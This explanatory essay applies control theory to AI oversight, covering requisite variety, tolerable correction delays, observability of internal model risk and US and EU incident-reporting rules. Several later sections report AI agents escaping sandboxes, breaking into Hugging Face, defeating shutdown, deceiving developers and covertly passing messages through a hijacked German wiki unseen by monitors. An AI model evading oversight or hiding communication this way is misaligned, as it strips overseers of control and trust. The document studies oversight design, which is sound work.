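Suppose a system has three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator's response always leads to outcome A. In the third, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to A and one that leads to B. A has a probability of 5/6 and B has a probability of 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the response that leads to A, the entropy falls to zero. The general proof works the same way. Whenever a regulator mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state, shifting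 probability towards the more likely outcome lowers the entropy. If the responses lead to the same outcome, the coin toss is unnecessary and the second condition rules it out. A good regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state.

A regulator that gives the same response in every state can satisfy the theorem, even though it has no model in the ordinary sense. For example, an official who shuts down every AI system regardless of what it does might qualify. The theorem also doesn't require the outcome to be desirable, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F (177 °C) produces outcomes with very low entropy. And it assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, whereas an ordinary thermostat measures only the resulting temperature.

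Janssen limits the theorem further, to bodies that sense, decide and can affect what happens next, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who only writes a report afterwards. For the bodies it covers, the useful lesson is about consistency, which is easy to test. If two duty officers given the same case file choose responses with different outcomes, some of the uncertainty comes from the body itself.

### Whether people can control more capable AI

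Ashby's law, that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, also appears in a pessimistic argument about the future. According to this argument, an AI system more capable than people can do more different things than people can answer, so people can't control it.

The first premise leaves out Ashby's assumption about columns. People need a separate response for each behaviour only if no response works for several of them and the behaviours threaten an essential variable. The number of things a system can do is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to keep safe. For example, a program that prints 128 random bits can produce more different outputs than anyone could read, but none of them threatens an essential variable.

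A stronger version of the argument is that a more capable system might defeat the shared responses themselves, for example by finding ways round a sandbox or stopping a shutdown command from working. Each such discovery adds a case in which the old response fails. People would then keep control only if they found new responses as quickly as the system found ways past the old ones. Ashby's law is not enough to predict whether they would.

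In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can make advanced AI safer but never completely safe, and that partial safety isn't enough when human survival is at stake. Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a self-improving superintelligence, and regards restricted environments and shut-off mechanisms as temporary measures at best. An oversight body for today's agents has the narrower task of keeping a few chosen variables within limits. Success at that task is not evidence that the same responses would work against the superintelligence Yampolskiy describes.

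In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between a weaker and a stronger AI model. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. They then estimated the success rate of a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a stronger one that then checks the next. With a total gap of 400 points, the rate was 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in a search for flaws hidden in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

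These estimates come from games between language models and don't measure how a ministry or a monitoring team would perform, but they are still evidence against any plan that relies on weaker systems simply watching stronger ones. At the same gap in ability, oversight succeeded about five times as often in the debate as in the wargame, so a designer may be able to improve oversight a good deal by changing the overseer's task.

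### Who decides what counts as different

Every count so far depends on how somebody divided the world into kinds. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, points out that only two states matter for a thermostat marked from 0 to 100, because it can only switch the heater on or off. Someone managing a lake's water level would count different states from someone protecting its fish. A regulator that wanted to look well equipped could merge its 64 kinds of incident into eight, and a critic could split them into 640.

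Counting remedies prevents this. It involves listing the incidents, marking every response that would bring each one to an acceptable outcome, and finding the smallest set of responses that covers the whole list. The butler needs two responses. He still needs only two if Mr A is divided into a tired Mr A and a cheerful Mr A, because both drink sherry. Splitting an incident into ten changes the count only if some of the ten need a new remedy, in which case the split was worth making.

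This count still depends on which outcomes people call acceptable, a choice about goals, as the shutdown example showed. It also depends on the list being complete. One precaution is to have people outside the body write test incidents that its staff haven't seen, and record how often the staff have a response that works.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to control a system. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and concerns only how entries can be arranged in a table. Evidence can still show whether a particular table meets the law's assumption. Dewhurst's warning is useful to oversight bodies, because a body that applied the law literally might hire staff to match every kind of incident when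 a sandbox or a shared remedy would have been enough.

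## Working out how late a correction can arrive

An oversight body can have a suitable response to every incident and still fail because it responds too late. In the power-grid example, the designer simply chose a limit of 72 hours. For some problems, control theory offers a way to calculate the limit, which depends on how strongly the body reacts and whether the problem grows while people are dealing with it.

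### Adding up the links

A correction takes six steps. Somebody has to notice the change, report it, interpret it, decide on a response and act, and the action has to take effect. Suppose a testing institute checks AI models for dangerous new abilities every 13 weeks, and a regulator can order the developer to build a safeguard against any the institute finds.

| Link | What happens | Average | Longest |
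|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The institute runs its tests | 6.5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Reporting | Testers write up the result and send it to the regulator | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Interpreting | Experts judge whether the ability is dangerous | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Deciding | A committee that meets every four weeks orders a safeguard | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Acting | The developer builds the safeguard | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
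| Taking effect | Users move to the protected version | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| **Total** | | **21.5 weeks** | **39 weeks** |

Noticing a new ability takes 6.5 weeks on average because it can appear at any time between two tests. The committee's schedule adds an average of two weeks for the same reason, even if its members agree within minutes.

A designer can add the averages to get the average total, and the longest times to get the worst case. Deadlines that people usually meet are harder to combine. If each link meets its deadline 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six do so in only 74% of cases, so timing whole cases from start to finish is worthwhile. Time when steps overlap counts only once. If the developer starts building the safeguard as soon as the report arrives, the six weeks of building overlap with the six weeks of interpreting and deciding, and the average total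 falls to 15.5 weeks. The drawback is that the developer will build some safeguards against abilities that the experts later judge harmless.

### When a problem stays the same size until someone corrects it

Suppose a safeguard should block about 1,000 of every million requests to a model. Dangerous requests get through if it blocks far fewer, and legitimate users are obstructed if it blocks far more. An update raises the rate to 1,100 blocked requests per million. Each month, the regulator orders the company to remove half of the deviation in the latest available figures. The table shows how the rate changes when those figures are one month old and when they are three months old.

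| Age of figures | Start | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,100 | 1,000 | 988 | 1,006 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Three months | 1,100 | 1,100 | 950 | 875 | 1,013 | 1,150 |

With the older figures, the regulator is still ordering reductions after the number has fallen below 1,000. It then overcorrects in the other direction, and by month 15 the deviation is larger than the original, even though nothing else has disturbed the system since the update.

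The general rule comes from a short equation. Let u be the deviation, b the rate at which the body corrects it and Δ the delay. If the body corrects continuously, then:

du/dt = −b·u(t − Δ)

At the border between swings that die out and swings that grow, the deviation keeps swinging at a constant size, as in u = cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the swing. Substituting this gives ω·sin(ωt) = b·cos(ωt − ωΔ). The two sides match at all times if ω = b and ωΔ = π/2, which means that the correction runs a quarter of a cycle late. The loop is stable for shorter delays, when bΔ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Itkin (2026) gives the full proof in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*.

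A body that corrects at a rate of 50% a month can therefore tolerate a delay of up to 1.57 ÷ 0.5, or about 3.1 months. At that limit, a full swing takes four times the delay, a little over a year. The body will overshoot at much shorter delays too, because the deviation returns smoothly to zero only if bΔ is no more than about 0.37, which here means a delay of at most 22 days.

The regulator in the table had a delay of three months, just inside the limit, but its corrections still made matters worse because it decided once a month, which adds to the delay. With monthly decisions and figures three months old, the highest safe rate is about 45% a month. Itkin likewise found that longer intervals between decisions reduced the margin of stability.

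### When the gap grows by itself

Some problems grow until somebody deals with them. Let a be the rate at which such a gap grows:

du/dt = a·u(t) − b·u(t − Δ)

The body must correct faster than the gap grows, so b has to exceed a. It also has an upper limit, above which the corrections cause growing swings. Looking again for a swing of constant size gives two conditions, a = b·cos(ωΔ) and ω = b·sin(ωΔ). Dividing the second by the first gives:

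tan(ωΔ) = ωΔ/(aΔ)

For angles between zero and a quarter-turn, the tangent is larger than the angle, so this equation has a solution only if aΔ is below 1. As aΔ approaches 1, the upper limit on b falls until it meets the lower one, and beyond that point no strength of proportional correction can keep the gap from growing. The delay must therefore be shorter than 1/a months. A quantity growing at rate a doubles every 0.693/a months, so this limit is about 1.44 doubling times.

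For AI, the gap is the difference between what systems can do and what safeguards cover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a similar capability–control gap and cautions that neither side has an agreed measure. A rough substitute for capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a November 20 report by *MIT Technology Review*, reports a doubling time of four months from METR's original chart and continued exponential growth in some abilities.

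If the gap also doubles every four months, a is 0.173 per month and the longest tolerable delay is about 5.8 months. The table shows how the range of workable correction rates shrinks as the delay approaches that limit.

| Delay | Lowest rate that works | Highest rate that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% a month | 146% a month |
| 3 months | 17% a month | 42% a month |
| 5 months | 17% a month | 21% a month |
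| 6 months | None | None |

The testing institute's average delay of 21.5 weeks is about five months, so the regulator would have to choose its correction rate almost exactly. The worst case of 39 weeks, or nine months, is far outside the limit. Testing every four weeks and building safeguards while the experts deliberate would cut the worst case to 20 weeks, or 4.6 months, without anyone working faster.

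### How far to trust the 5.8 months

The limit depends on which doubling time the designer uses. In January, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and one of 89 days since 2024. These give limits of about 10 months and 4.2 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and every version changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% change would move the limit to between 5.2 and 6.3 months. The time horizons were much less certain, but the formula uses only their growth rate.

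That rate may be rising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the four-month doubling time shortened in proportion, the limit would fall to 2.9 months, with a range of 1.9 to 4.4. A body designed around last year's figure could then fail to hold the gap even if it were no slower than before.

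Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's trend were 33 times those in OpenAI's own data on how its staff use AI, and 41 times those in Google's. A constant exaggeration would not affect the limit on delay, but Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, and slower growth would allow a longer delay. For a regulator worried about attacks on computer systems, the benchmark trend may still be the better guide, because an attacker, like a benchmark, can often check automatically whether an attempt has worked.

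Each doubling in task length also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady trend in task length therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the work of safeguarding models grows steadily.

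The equation's most doubtful assumption is that only the uncovered part of AI's abilities grows, so an ability stays covered once a safeguard exists. If stronger models outgrow old safeguards, the total to be covered keeps growing, and correction in proportion to the gap can at best hold the uncovered share at a/(a + b·e^(−aΔ)). With a correction rate of 50% a month and a delay of three months, that share is about 37%. A regulator would then need safeguards that expand along with the models, because repairing gaps one at a time would leave more uncovered every month.

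So the 5.8-month figure is best treated as a warning level. A body with a one-year delay would fail under any of these doubling times, and one with a one-month delay would have some margin under all of them.

### A simulated authority that reacts late

Neither formula accounts for how the governed system might react to the authority. Itkin included such reactions in a simulation of 240 agents, simple programs much less capable than the AI agents that companies run. At each of 500 steps, an agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical. Radical behaviour brought the largest reward but also the heaviest punishment. The chance of punishment rose with the general level of misbehaviour the authority had observed some number of steps earlier.

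Itkin used three types of agent. Fixed agents chose actions at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents had no memory of earlier punishments and misbehaved whenever the alarm was low. Learning agents kept a running estimate of how much reward each action had brought in each situation. Itkin ran each combination of agent type and delay 50 times and counted a run as a runaway if radicals exceeded 40% of the population at any point in the second half of the run.

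| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents were stable in 90% of runs when the delay was two steps, but 62% of runs ended in a runaway when it was three. The agents misbehaved while the alarm was low, and all of them had already changed their behavior by the time punishment arrived. Learning agents did better because they remembered earlier punishments. Runs with fixed agents never ended in a runaway, but this should give an authority little reassurance because punishment had no effect on those agents.

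How abruptly the authority responded also mattered. In runs with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the most gradual response led to a runaway 16% of the time and the most abrupt 64%. Itkin also tried an authority that learned how much force to use. Runaways fell from 32% to 20%, but with 50 runs the difference could be due to chance.

The term "runaway" overstates the result, because the swings were bounded and the average share of radicals in the second half of a run never exceeded 30%. The percentages also depend on Itkin's choice of cut-off. At a delay of 20 steps, the figure for reactive agents would be 100% with a cut-off of 30% and 64% with a cut-off of 50%. The steps do not correspond to days or months, so the table does not give a deadline for a real regulator. The useful result is the mechanism, which would apply to any company that relaxes its precautions when it sees little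 enforcement.

### People in slow loops

The swings in these models come from fixed rules, but experienced managers did not foresee them in the best-known experiment on the subject. Sterman (1987) analysed the beer distribution game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next, and orders and deliveries take several weeks. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards, and nothing else changes. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

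Sterman kept the 11 of 48 games that had reliable records, which gave 44 players, including students and senior executives. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Every game produced large swings, with an average period of 21 weeks. Weekly customer demand had risen by four cases, but factories' weekly orders rose by an average of 28 at their peak.

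The main cause was that players ignored much of the beer they had already ordered. Sterman estimated the fraction of this beer that each player took into account when placing the next order. The best value was 1, but the average was 0.34. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

Two of the factories show the difference this made. One player ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall every week and ignored beer already on the way. Orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. Another player counted all the beer on the way and ordered about a third of the remaining shortfall each week. This factory faced larger swings in its customer's orders and still reduced them.

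Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. Asked to sketch customer demand, they drew a large rise and fall, and some refused to believe that demand had been constant. An oversight body could make the same mistake by blaming an unpredictable industry for swings that the body's own late corrections had caused. Better information about the industry might not be enough to prevent the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all their players how demand was distributed, and the swings still grew from one supplier to the next.

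Other experiments varied the delay. In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), Ernst Diehl and Sterman asked people to control an inventory while sales varied at random. The players did worse when delays were longer and when their own decisions had stronger side effects on sales. In the harder versions, many did worse than a rule that made no corrections. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer used a simulated forest fire, a problem that grows by itself. Participants acted as fire chief, sending units around a map, and lost more forest when the units' reports arrived late. They could have compensated by letting the units decide more for themselves, but they generally did not.

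These were short games with inexperienced players, whereas a regulator has months to think and can talk to the companies it oversees. It can also use the remedy the games suggest, which is to keep a list of corrections it has ordered that have not yet taken effect. Before ordering anything new, staff would subtract the expected effect of everything on the list. Wiener's second loop did the same for a ship's rudder.

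### If the delay cannot be shortened

Some delay will remain however well an oversight body organises its work. To deal with that delay, the body can react more gently, predict what the system it governs will do, act on early signs of trouble, or slow that system down.

Gentler reactions work well for a problem that doesn't grow on its own. Halving the correction rate from 50% to 25% a month doubles the tolerable delay to 6.3 months, though the problem then lasts longer. But if the problem doubles every four months when left alone, any correction rate below 17% a month lets it keep growing, so a body that responds to instability by becoming more cautious may lose control of it.

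An oversight body can use prediction to respond to the gap it expects when a correction takes effect, which in theory removes the limit on delay. If a correction takes six months and the gap doubles every four, the body should prepare for a gap 2.8 times as large as today's, less the effect of corrections already under way. But errors in the estimated growth rate build up over the delay. If the gap actually doubled every three months, it would reach four times today's size, and the body would have prepared for only about 70% of it. Forecasting may also be getting harder, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

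A body can also start its response before the problem is large. With the same six-month delay and four-month doubling time, it would have to act by the time the gap reached 35% of the largest tolerable size. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues more broadly for early action, noting that border closures can contain a pandemic at the start, when little is known about it, but may achieve little once the disease has spread. Similarly, by the time people understand what an AI system can do in practice, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

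If an oversight body acts on every early sign and one sign in ten leads to real harm, nine in ten of its responses will be to false alarms. Acting on every sign is still worthwhile if the harm would be more than ten times as damaging as a response and the response reliably prevents it. This favours responses that are easy to reverse, such as postponing a release by two weeks, over permanent bans.

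### Slowing the governed system

The remaining option is to reduce the growth rate. If the institute could not shorten its worst-case delay of nine months, the gap would have to take at least about 6.2 months to double. Slowing can take many forms, such as OpenAI's pauses in training or a stock exchange's halt in trading, but a regulator needs a rule for deciding how much to slow and for how long.

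*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a cap on how much a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. In the paper's model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is sure which. People learn both by scaling it up, which cannot be undone, and by waiting, which postpones any benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

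The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology, using only its own information, then sets that path as a cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of limits or taxes gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The proof relies on the company's appetite for risk. If even the company prefers to go slower than the cap, perhaps because it expects bad news, society would want at least as much caution, so the regulator can let the company choose any speed below the cap.

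The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. When the number of technology levels is finite, only one policy with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit, would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later. This matters because a company may ignore a limit that it expects the regulator to abandon.

The theorems do not supply a number for the cap. They also assume that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit perfectly. An AI regulator would have to choose a measure, such as the computing power used in training or the number of users, and companies might find ways to make models more capable without increasing it. A cap in one country may do little if developers elsewhere keep scaling up.

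Even a well-enforced limit has drawbacks. If a medical model would save 1,000 lives a month, delaying it by two months results in 2,000 deaths it would have prevented. Slower use also gives people fewer chances to learn from small failures. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both drawbacks, so their regulator should relax the cap when the evidence is good. They also show that their results still hold if waiting gives people time to develop safeguards, which strengthens the case for a lower cap early on.

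### Harms that cannot be undone

Stability is a sensible goal if deviations do little lasting damage. An overcautious safeguard annoys users for a few months, and then the company adjusts it. For permanent harms, stability is the wrong goal, because a loop can return to its target after the harm has happened. If someone publishes a stolen model, the company can improve its security within a day, but the copies will remain in circulation.

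For irreversible harms, the designer has to look at how high the essential variable goes and how long it stays in a dangerous state. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone will use an unprotected ability to cause irreversible harm. If the body takes five months to close the gap, the chance of harm is about 4.9%, even if the loop is stable and never overshoots. Closing the gap in one month would reduce it to 1%. Keeping the five-month delay but adding a barrier that cuts the monthly chance to 0.1% would reduce it to about 0.5%.

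## Checking what the body can see

An oversight body that reacts quickly can still react to the wrong thing if its sensors cover only part of what it governs. For example, complaints about public chatbots may be falling while a company tests a far more dangerous model on its own computers. Control theory has a test for whether measurements of one part of a system reveal the state of another, and a designer can apply it before installing any sensors.

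### Kalman's test on two kinds of risk

Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict its later behaviour. The outputs are the quantities one can measure directly. A system is observable if one can work out its whole state from its outputs over time.

Take a company whose risk has two parts, each scored in points. Internal risk, x₁, comes from models that only its own staff use, and it grows at rate g as the company trains more capable ones. Public risk, x₂, comes from models that anyone can use. Releases add to it at rate r, and it fades at rate d as users abandon old models and safeguards improve:

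dx₁/dt = g·x₁

dx₂/dt = r·x₁ − d·x₂

A release doesn't lower x₁, because the company keeps its own copy of the model. The regulator measures only public models, so its output is y = x₂. Kalman's test is based on how much each risk contributes to the output and its rate of change.

| | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | 0 | 1 |
| Rate of change of y | r | −d |

The system is observable if these four entries form a matrix of full rank, which for a 2 × 2 matrix means that its determinant isn't zero. The determinant is 0·(−d) − 1·r = −r, so the system passes only if r is not zero. In that case the regulator can calculate the risk it doesn't measure:

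x₁ = (dy/dt + d·y)/r

If public risk is 50 points and rising by 5 a month, with d at 10% a month and r at 20%, internal risk is (5 + 5)/0.2 = 50 points.

If the company releases nothing, r is zero and x₁ drops out of the second equation. The public figures are then the same whether internal risk is 0 points or 1,000. Collecting them for longer doesn't help, because higher rates of change only repeat combinations of the rows already in the matrix, as *Controllability and Observability*, a textbook chapter, shows. Gilbert (1963) concluded more generally that an unobservable system has patterns of behaviour that nobody can discover from the available measurements.

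Slow releases pass the test but leave the regulator with a poor view of internal risk. The table uses the same fading rate and assumes that internal risk doubles every four months. The middle column shows the error in estimated internal risk if the regulator misjudges the growth of public risk by one point a month. The last column shows how long a sudden 50-point rise in internal risk takes to add five points to public risk.

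| Release rate | Error in estimate | Time to show |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a month | 5 points | 15 days |
| 2% a month | 50 points | 4.1 months |
| Zero | No estimate possible | Never |

At the 2% rate, the hidden rise has itself doubled by the time it shows.

A regulator that measured only internal models would also fail the test, because x₁ does not depend on x₂. This failure does less harm, because the regulator's initial error about public risk shrinks by 10% a month, halving about every seven months, whereas with no releases an error about internal risk doubles every four months. A regulator that can have only one sensor, and can't count on regular releases, should therefore put it inside the company.

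No regulator knows r, g and d for a real company, and the company can change r at any time. If the regulator assumes r is 20% when it is really 10%, its estimate of internal risk will be half the true figure. The structure of the model still carries over to institutions. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* describes a rule by Liu and coworkers that needs only a diagram. The designer draws an arrow from each quantity to every other quantity that affects how it changes, and groups together any quantities that can reach one another along the arrows. Every group with no arrow coming in from outside needs at least one sensor. Here the only arrow runs from public risk to internal risk, so one sensor on public risk is enough. Without releases, the arrow disappears and both quantities need sensors. However, the rule treats low and high release rates the same, so it does not reveal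 the errors in the table.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that a linear system's responses to outside inputs determine only the part of it that is both observable and controllable. He also found that when a system's equations change over time, a stable model and an unstable one can fit the same responses. A company may therefore have a clean public record whether its risks are under control or growing.

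### How much information is enough

A sensor in the right place also has to deliver enough information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum needed to control a quantity that grows when left alone. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) states that, in the simplest case, when the quantity grows by a factor of A between reports, a controller can keep it bounded only if each report carries more than log₂ A bits. The controller therefore needs more than one bit per doubling time.

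As the gap between AI's abilities and its safeguards grows, a regulator's uncertainty about its size grows in proportion. If the regulator knows that the gap is between 100 and 200 points, the range is 100 points wide. One doubling time later, it runs from 200 to 400 and is 200 points wide. A correction can move the whole range down but can't make it narrower. The answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the gap exceeds 300, narrows the range back to 100 points. With no reports at all, the range would be 800 points wide after three doublings.

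When several quantities grow independently, the minimum number of bits is the sum of the bits needed for each, and quantities that fade on their own add nothing. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) notes that for linear systems this total doesn't depend on how one models the disturbances.

For a single trend that doubles every four months, the minimum is three bits a year, or three well-chosen yes-or-no answers. But if a company runs 10,000 agents, each with its own fault that doubles every hour, the minimum is 10,000 bits an hour. A reviewer who answers one yes-or-no question a minute supplies at most 60 bits an hour, so the company would need 167 reviewers on duty at all times. A modest network connection could carry the same information in a hundredth of a second, which is a good reason to leave this part of the sensing to software. If all 10,000 faults grow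 from one shared cause, the minimum falls to one bit an hour, provided somebody knows about the cause.

These are only minimums. The theorem guarantees that a quantity stays bounded, but the bound may be far above the oversight body's limit. The theorem also assumes that every bit is relevant and arrives in time. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting point are fundamentally different problems, although similar methods handle all three in linear systems.

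Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out the most that a controller can gain from what it learns:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left side is how much a controller reduces uncertainty about the system when it uses measurements. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction it can achieve without measurements, and I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that the controller's reading carries about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore removes at most one further bit of uncertainty.

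Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make the switch's position any more certain. With one bit of information, it can turn the switch off every time. But if the controller had a button that turned the switch off from either position, it wouldn't need to look. Restoring a tested version of a model every night works like that button. If a fleet of agents could be in any of 16 equally likely conditions and the nightly reset reduces these to four, a monitor that supplies one bit can at best reduce them to two.

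A report's length doesn't determine I(X;C). If a company would have sent the same 200 pages whatever condition its models were in, the report contains no information about that condition. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, uses this idea to define observability without linear equations. A system is perfectly observable if no two of its states can produce the same reading, so the reading leaves no uncertainty about the state. An oversight body can apply this definition by listing the conditions that matter and checking whether any two would produce the same report. It should check silence first, because silence from a company may mean that there was no incident, that the company failed to notice one, or that the law didn't require it to report one.

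### What has to happen before a company reports

Three American states have laws on reporting AI incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, using four categories. Three cover death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls.

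The EU's AI Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that have signed it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives most of the periods in the table.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
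| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

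California's reporting periods start on the day the developer discovers an incident, so they don't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. Reports on this timetable come too late to stop the incident they describe, but they can help a regulator prevent later ones.

The triggers are a bigger problem than the deadlines. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four American categories apply only after harm has occurred. The fourth doesn't require harm, but the model must have deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the investigation that a reporting law is meant to start. Arnold and Llerena conclude that even the escape of OpenAI's models and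 their break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July arguably fell outside the laws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states flatly that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident, but it leaves out the fourth category, so Arnold and Llerena's more cautious conclusion is safer.

A regulator that hears about containment failures only when they cause harm cannot easily tell from a lack of reports whether failures are rare. If one failure in 200 causes reportable harm, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 failures produce no report. KQED asked how often models in development had gone astray at companies that chose not to mention it, and found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such failures, but this may reflect greater openness as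 much as a worse record.

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. This includes unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone is harmed. They argue that a wide trigger is reasonable when each report is short, but short reports leave out much of what a regulator needs. The state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, while the EU code calls for the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. Arnold and Llerena also want to know how long a breach went undetected and whether the company's own monitoring found it. This would let a regulator measure the first link in its loop, which it can now only guess at.

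### Regular reports on internal models

Incident triggers, however broad, don't measure internal risk while nothing is visibly going wrong. Companies usually use their most capable models before anyone else does, and may run them with fewer safeguards, particularly during tests. The EU's reporting duty begins only when a company places a model on the market. In the two-state model, this amounts to ignoring x₁ until r rises above zero.

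A periodic report on internal models would measure x₁ directly, so the system would pass Kalman's test at any release rate. Arnold and Llerena also give practical reasons for periodic reports. Staff could deal with an emergency first and write about it later. A fixed schedule would also remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a launch, an argument they credit to METR. For a trend that doubles every four months, a quarterly report is frequent enough under the data-rate theorem, because each report needs to carry only three-quarters of a bit. However, it could add as much as three months to the body's delay, a large part of the 5.8 months that such a trend allows. A quarterly report is useless for agents whose faults double every hour.

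Kodama and Chen explain that California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The requirement applies only if a developer makes such an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. They also find that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about internal use, so the information may never reach a body that could act on it.

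In August 2026 OpenAI went further and called on California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had lobbied against the same law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, objected that the cost could form a "moat" around companies that can already afford such monitoring, but accepted that the protection might still be necessary. A short periodic report would cost a small developer much less than continuous monitoring, so the two proposals don't have to apply to the same companies.

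### The German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant public wiki in German and passed messages to one another there for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, none of the monitoring in place caught this, and outside researchers eventually found it. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on September 5 and called it a case of misalignment.

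The data were plentiful and public, but there was no sensor monitoring that part of the internet, or rule that would have triggered an alarm at 300 strange posts a day.

The case also shows how a reporting rule works when no harm is evident. Nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage, so neither the EU code's five-day deadline for security breaches nor its 15-day deadline for serious harm clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission. A spokesperson confirmed receipt but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders can't judge whether the company reported "without undue delay".

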